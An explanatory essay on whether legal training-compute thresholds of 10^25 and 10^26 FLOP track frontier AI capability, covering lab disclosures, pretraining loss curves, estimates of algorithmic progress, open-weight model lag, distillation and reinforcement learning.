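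McCandlish did not name the models or give their totals, and it is unclear how Anthropic counts compute. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Other counting choices could still change a total several-fold. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, has it write training text for a smaller one, and then trains the smaller model with 8 × 10^25. The smaller model is below the threshold if the company counts only the second run, and far above it if the company counts both. Epoch AI raised the same question about GPT-5 and left it open. A company may also resume pretraining an old model and release the result under a new name, in which case the total depends on whether the company counts the earlier training.

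The statement also covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of training compute, pointed out in the same discussion that it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that releases twelve models in a year and trains the best five with 3 × 10^26 FLOP each can truthfully report that most of its models were below 10^26. One of the other seven could have advanced the frontier for a few weeks before a larger model replaced it. Nesov guesses that several models in the Opus 4 series, and possibly Opus 5, were below 10^26 FLOP, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it.

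Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 is a guess, and the disclosure showed how far off such guesses can be. Nesov had earlier given about the same figure for the Opus 4 models, which is at least three times too high if they are among the models McCandlish meant. Part of the difference may come from how operations are counted. Chips can perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, so the same chips running for the same time can produce quite different totals.

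The disclosure still counts against the strict form of the ranking claim. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is right, at least one Claude model advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a quarter of the compute xAI had used about a year earlier, so the most capable model available at that time was not the one trained with the most compute. One could fairly reply that only models trained at about the same time should be compared, because Grok-3 came from an older generation of methods and the argument for the ranking claim assumed that everyone uses the same algorithms. But an operation performed in 2026 counts the same toward a legal threshold as one performed in 2024.

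*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capability, according to 机器之心. It also argues that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, so this conclusion suits its policy position. The conclusion is also a forecast, and Nesov expects Anthropic itself to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

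### What the loss curves add

Kaplan published these remarks with a record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, in reply to a similar record that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published in November. Both companies had kept such figures secret. They matter here because loss responds to training compute more regularly than any other quantity does.

To measure loss, a developer gives a model some text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. With p₁ to pₙ for those probabilities, the loss is

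L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and one that gives them a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Many researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexities here are 2 and 4, as if the model were choosing among two or four equally likely tokens.

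OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve also steepened. Its models' loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later to 0.237 with Fable 5.2.

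It would be natural to infer that the companies had started much larger training runs. The curves can't establish that. Researchers usually describe the relationship between loss and compute with a formula like this one:

L = L₀ + A ÷ (E × C)^α

C is the compute used in pretraining, and E is algorithmic efficiency. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. C and E appear only as a product, effective compute, so a sudden fall in loss shows that effective compute rose quickly but not whether compute or efficiency caused the rise.

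Kaplan credits algorithms, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) explains OpenAI's curve differently in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research while quickly enlarging its runs on chips it already had. If gw is right, part of the fall comes from raw compute, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw presents this as the default explanation that others should have to beat, not as an established fact.

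The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between earlier and later models, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and an artifact seems less likely because Anthropic's curve bends in the same year.

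The losses are also a poor guide to capability when companies differ in what they do after pretraining. The table combines them with the AECI scores that 机器之心 reports. Losses are comparable only within one company, because companies use different test text and tokens.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
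| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which takes place after loss is measured. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have done the same, if the estimates based on GPT-4.5's chips are right.

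Kaplan's examples don't rule out that o3 used more training compute than GPT-4o. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, but California's law counts it toward training compute, so two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different totals. The difference was probably modest for o3, because developers were still early in scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level. Nobody outside the companies can assume that the difference is still modest for the models of late 2026.

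Sometimes loss is a poor guide even to how well a model has learned from its text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No company would publish such a result, but less obvious changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could shift the loss without changing what the model can do.

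Over longer periods, capability does rise as loss falls. Among the 2026 Claude models in the table, those with lower loss have higher AECI scores. Size doesn't fully determine the order, though. Opus 5.5 comes from a smaller line than Fable, yet it beat Fable 5.1 on both measures a month later. A smaller model doesn't always take less compute to train, because a developer can train it on more text, so only Anthropic knows whether Opus 5.5 is another exception to the ranking claim.

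Outsiders also see only part of the ranking. Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, and the strongest, from November, scores 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. In early December, therefore, the public couldn't use Anthropic's frontier model, and nobody outside the company had estimated its training compute.

### One run or the whole company

A compute threshold counts the operations that went into one model. Before training that model, a company has usually trained many smaller ones to find out which data and methods work, and some of those runs fail. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. It bases this on press reports of OpenAI's finances, and estimates that the company's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

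The final training run is a small part of such a budget. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. GPT-4.5's training cost would then be at most about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to answering customers' questions.

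By 2026 the difference was probably even larger. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million H100-hours if the chips run at a third of their top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $170 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in those three months. The $10 billion also pays for serving customers, so it overstates the research budget. Even so, a company can keep every model below 10^26 FLOP and still use an enormous amount of compute. Kaplan also acknowledges that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

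Total research compute might therefore predict capability better than the size of one run. A plausible reason is that the final run supplies C in the formula above, while experiments raise E. A company that spends ten times as much on experiments may find enough improvements to produce a more capable model with a smaller final run. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which was more capable despite a smaller final run, while total spending rose.

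One such case is weak evidence. Research spending and capability have both risen nearly every year, so they would appear related even if neither affected the other. Comparing companies at the same date would be more informative. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and by November 2026 Anthropic's best released model led OpenAI's on the AECI by 179.4 to 176.4. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which could explain the three-point gap. Capability may also drive compute spending, since a company with a better model attracts more customers and needs more chips to serve them.

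A proper comparison requires knowing how much compute each company uses for research rather than for serving customers, and how that research compute is split between experiments and final runs. Anthropic has begun to publish something close to this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and research by AI systems took about 12%. These figures don't separate final runs from experiments, and without a total, they can't be converted into amounts to compare with another company's.

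DeepSeek also complicates the company-level version of the claim. Its reasoning model R1 matched OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI presumes that DeepSeek had spent only a fraction as much on development. But R1 came out after o1, so DeepSeek could learn from what OpenAI had already shown to be possible. A larger research budget may give a company a lead of only months.

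## How soon do smaller training runs catch up?

A compute threshold will miss a developer only months behind the leader if that developer can match the leader's model with less compute than the threshold. How soon that happens depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts published estimates of that decline at between threefold and 60-fold a year. Legislators have years to revise a threshold after a new danger appears if the true rate is near threefold, but only months if it is near 60-fold.

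### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. The cleanest test would be to train models with old and new methods at the same scale, but nobody wants to spend a frontier budget on old methods. Most estimates therefore rely on models that companies have released. For each model, researchers need a release date, a capability score and an estimate of training compute.

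Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes two ways of using such data. One is to pick a score and draw a line on a graph through the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and another took 10^24 a year later, the compute needed fell tenfold in a year. Each line is usually based on only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot.

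The other way is to fit a single equation relating capability to compute and date across many models. This uses more of the data, but the answer depends on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating.

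In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), Aaron Scher plotted lines for models released between 2023 and 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The table compares Scher's results with several later estimates and with a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the source of the familiar threefold figure.

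| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, models of 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted equation | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines on a graph | Mostly pretraining | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
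| Scher, median of the lines | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | – |
| Scher, weighted mean of the lines | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | – |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | All training, including later stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | Catching up with an existing model | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

### Why the estimates differ

The low and high figures partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study counted only improvements in pretraining, while Scher's benchmark scores also include gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

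Scher also distinguishes catch-up, which is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model, from frontier progress, which is how much further better methods would take the leader on the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on text written by a stronger model, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A compute threshold fails when someone catches up while staying below it, so catch-up is the more relevant rate here, and the threefold figure is probably too low.

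The 60-fold figure is probably too high. Scher fitted a separate rate for each score from 5 to 60 in steps of five, weighted the scores up to 45 by judgment, and averaged the rates on a logarithmic scale. At a score of 45, the fitted rate is about 30,000-fold a year. Grok-3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The rate is so high because xAI had used more compute than the capability required, not because methods improved that much in a week. Even without Grok-3, the rate at that score is about 3,000-fold a year, based on models released within seven months of one another. Dropping that score altogether, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

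A critic in the discussion under Scher's post raised two further reasons for doubt. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer questions, which offsets part of the reduction in training compute. Scher accepts the first point but thinks the second matters little for catastrophic risk, because answering a question costs little compared with what a determined attacker can spend. The critic's forecast was close to Scher's. The critic expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, to fall about 13-fold in a year, while Scher expected 20-fold.

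Estimates from comparing individual models vary just as widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from the scores of OpenAI's models that the training compute needed for a given score falls two- to fivefold a year. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That pace would amount to a roughly 40-fold fall over a year, although the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

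Some of the agreement around threefold is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the gain at about three- to fourfold a year. One is the 2024 study, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of running models, which need not fall together with the cost of training them.

Ho has a more basic worry about the high rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year its methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models are not very different in design. The design changes that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues traced in their experiments account for only about a 2.2-fold gain a year at 10^23 FLOP. Ho suspects that better data supplies much of the rest, since developers now filter their text heavily and pay billions of dollars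 for specialized training material, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

A rate of 10- to 20-fold seems the most reasonable working figure for matching benchmark scores, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. The rate for dangerous abilities could be different, and nobody has plotted how the training compute needed to reach them has changed over time.

### From a yearly rate to a date

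Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took C FLOP to train, and the compute needed for it then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years a developer needs C ÷ g^t. Setting this equal to a legal threshold T and solving for t gives

t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

If C is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5, and T is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, then C ÷ T is 30, and its natural logarithm is 3.40. At a rate of threefold a year, t is 3.40 ÷ 1.10, or about 3.1 years. The next table adds other rates and the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the three state laws.

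| Yearly fall in compute | Time until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 20-fold | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 10 months |

The tenfold difference between the two thresholds gives the EU about two extra years at the slowest rate and about seven extra months at the fastest. A larger first run also adds time, but t grows only with the logarithm of C. If the capability had first appeared at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much compute, the EU would gain exactly one more year at a rate of tenfold a year.

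The formula assumes that C was the least compute that would have worked at the time. If the leader used more than it needed, as xAI seems to have done with Grok-3, runs below the threshold will catch up sooner. The formula also gives the date when a developer with the best available methods could train such a model below the threshold. A developer without access to another company's secrets would need longer, and somebody has to decide to train the model. The rate g may not be constant either. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so the compute needed could fall more slowly as it gets smaller.

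Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. Barnett's proposed regime would forbid training above a compute threshold, and the threshold would have to fall whenever a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained below it. If the compute needed to train such a model fell tenfold a year, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^23 within two years, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

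Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train such a model. A card that sustains 3 × 10^13 operations a second performs about 10^21 in a year. If training now takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives 11 years until a year on that card is enough if the compute needed falls threefold a year, five and a half years if it falls tenfold, and three if it falls 60-fold. These estimates extrapolate the trend much further than any data support, and progress could stop well before then if a capability requires some minimum amount of compute.

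### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, give more direct evidence of how quickly models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days after closed models they reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

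The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

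Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from the three months it had found in October 2025. The four-month lag equals 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for tasks that a model has not seen before.

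Even so, the difference in score can be small. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points when Moonshot launched it in October. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

These lags would tell us how soon a model below the threshold catches up only if open-weight models took little compute to train, and many probably did not. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. There seems to be no public figure for the training compute of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, but the usual formula gives an idea of the scale. Suppose Kimi K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, and that Moonshot trained it on the same 14.8 trillion tokens:

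6 × (154 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That would put Kimi K3 above the EU's threshold and well below California's, but both assumptions are guesses. If the model used half that share of its parameters, its training compute would fall below the EU's threshold. If Moonshot trained it on twice as much text, the compute would be nearly three times that threshold.

Solving the time formula for compute also suggests that a follower with a short lag may still need a large training run. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a follower four months behind needs a little under half of what the leader used. If it falls 60-fold, the follower needs about a quarter. At these rates, matching a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP or more, far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. For 10^25 FLOP to be enough after four months, the compute needed would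 have to fall 27,000-fold a year.

A model below the EU's compute threshold has already come near the frontier, at least on a broad set of benchmarks. In Scher's widest dataset, Grok 4 was the first model to score 65 on the Intelligence Index, on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI thinks its training cost about $500 million. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, passed the same score 82 days later, on 29 September, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. The true lag may be longer, because the dataset leaves out closed models whose compute nobody could estimate, and one of them may have reached 65 before Grok 4. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models. Even if so, its model was still near the frontier and below the threshold.

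*What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts open models 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history. It describes the stability of this gap as remarkable, given that their developers have far less money. This raises the question of whether developers with much smaller budgets could eventually catch up.

### Whether small budgets converge on the best models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models built on small, fixed budgets could approach the performance of the best ones. They call these models "meek" and expect the gap to narrow because each further increase in compute improves performance less.

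Their argument starts from the usual relationship between loss and compute, with constants from earlier experiments:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the floor below which the loss can't fall. A leader and a meek developer each begin with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. Both developers get these gains, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

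The difference in loss after t years is

ΔL = 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms in the last bracket shrink towards zero. The leader's shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first, but the leader soon has little loss left to remove while the meek model is still improving. These are the values the equation gives:

| Years | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Difference in loss |
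|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The leader's budget in the tenth year is about $340 million, which is realistic. In the twentieth year it would be about $110 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, so spending must slow before then. Slower growth in the leader's spending would only help the meek developer catch up. The date of the peak is much less certain. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older study, the peak comes after about ten years.

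The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models overall, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro had narrowed quickly. But a model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train, and when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

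The model also covers a developer with a fixed dollar budget, who benefits from cheaper chips. A developer who wants to stay below a fixed number of FLOP doesn't get that benefit. In the paper's terms, the second developer's effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year rather than 3.9-fold, so it would catch up more slowly.

A more serious objection, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge, is that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Only a tiny share of the tokens in ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model can learn arithmetic while barely lowering its average loss. The researchers are also unsure whether their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, because such models are no longer just getting closer to a fixed body of human text. Even at the peak in the table, when the leader spends 70 times as much,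 the difference in loss is only 0.20, and we can't tell from that number alone how much more the leader's model can do.

Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three authors of the meek-models paper, have since worked out when the convergence argument applies. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C. The meek developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. The measure favors meek models if

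P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t increases

This always holds when P has a maximum. If P has no maximum but is reasonably smooth, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than log(log C). Performance that rises steadily with log C, as capability indexes roughly do, grows much faster than that, so the leader keeps its advantage.

The same ability can fall on either side, depending on how one measures it. Suppose a task has n steps, a model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task that the model completes half the time has about

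n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 690. On a test of single steps the two models are less than one point apart and converging. On the length of task they can complete, the better model is ahead tenfold, and every further cut in its error rate extends the lead. Such cuts are expensive, since halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A leader whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year could manage one in under two years, while a meek developer would need more than three.

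This reply gives good reason to think that the largest spenders can stay ahead in ways that matter, but it gives much less support to a threshold meant to catch every model above a set level of danger. Fogelson and colleagues use chess to illustrate the difference. The best programs can keep improving against one another, but a cheap phone already beats any human champion, and a person who wants only to beat the champion does not need a better program. The researchers expect some dangerous abilities to work the same way, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Other dangers have no such ceiling. An attacker who must outpace active defenders, or break into as many systems as possible, gains from every improvement, so last year's frontier model may not be good enough.

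## Can other methods replace a large training run?

Even without better pretraining algorithms, a developer can build a capable model with little training compute. It can train the model on a stronger model's answers, add reinforcement learning, start from parameters someone else trained, or let the finished model work longer on each problem. In an essay written with the Google DeepMind newsletter AI Policy Perspectives, Epoch AI argues that legislators could offset more efficient pretraining by updating the compute threshold, but that these other methods are harder for thresholds to handle.

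The essay raises three issues. Some kinds of training can add far more capability per operation than others. Developers also use compute in ways the usual count leaves out, such as training a teacher model. And a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and computing time it has after training.

### Learning from a stronger model

In the classic form of distillation, a student model reads a text and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. The student learns more from the same text than it would in ordinary training, because the teacher's probabilities show which other tokens were plausible and not only which one came next. Outsiders rarely have access to a closed model's full probabilities, so they train the student on text written by the model, which is called synthetic data.

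DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter of the model's pretraining compute budget, and calls this an extreme case.

A student model that has already finished pretraining may need far less compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 2,000 tokens, training on them once would take about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold.

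The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples they discard. Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data or to train the teacher, the model that generates the synthetic data. The counting clause in *California SB 53* (2025) mentions neither synthetic data nor teachers.

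The EU rule is less clear when a company distills its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Technology's Legal Edge concludes that the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. On that reading, a small model that a company distills from its own larger one could have the larger model's legal status, while a rival's distilled model with the same abilities would not.

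### A worked count

Suppose one company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and another company trains a student with 4 × 10^24. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and writes one trillion tokens for the student. Writing text needs only the two operations per active parameter per token that a prediction takes:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

The student's developer might keep only the best tenth of the teacher's output, in which case the teacher would have to generate ten trillion tokens to supply one trillion. Each row of the table adds one item to the row above.

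| Compute included | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4 × 10^24 |
| The trillion tokens that the student trains on | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Nine trillion rejected tokens | 8 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's own training | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The Commission's method gives the student a total of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer uses all of the teacher's output and 8 × 10^24 if the developer discards 90%. Both totals are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the teacher would have to generate 15 trillion tokens for the student to reach it. The student exceeds California's threshold only if the teacher's own training is counted too.

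The student's developer may also not know how many active parameters the teacher has, although the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. The uncertainty makes little difference in this example, because the student's total would still be only 6 × 10^24 even if the teacher had five times as many parameters and the developer kept all its text.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would catch this student, but also many harmless models. A small customer-service model trained on a few thousand answers from the same teacher would have a total above 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would need another way to decide which students deserved attention.

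### The dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to get around geographic restrictions and collected the models' written reasoning. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and link it to shorter development times and lower training costs. They single out DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as models that benefited.

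China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including by US companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

Reuters found a similar disagreement in November, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

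The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the official disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector either. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs and compare the results.

The volume of text is also inconclusive. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, too few to have replaced ordinary pretraining data. They could still have mattered a great deal in later training, where developers use much smaller sets of selected examples.

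Cutting off access to American models would slow Chinese developers considerably if the US official is right, and less if the other two sources are. Either way, the compute count would change little, because a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would need only 4 × 10^21 FLOP to write ten billion tokens, about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

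Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a teacher's answers. The model attempts many problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

According to Epoch AI, 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, and took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

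Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning toward training compute, but R1-Zero's total is less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised it to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still just under the threshold. The Commission also lets developers exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score attempts when no simple program can. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

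Giving every operation equal weight in the count is a larger problem. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

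Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had spent it on more pretraining. The scaling formula in the meek-models paper supports this, because its exponent of 0.155 means that 10% more effective compute reduces the removable part of the loss by only about 1.5%.

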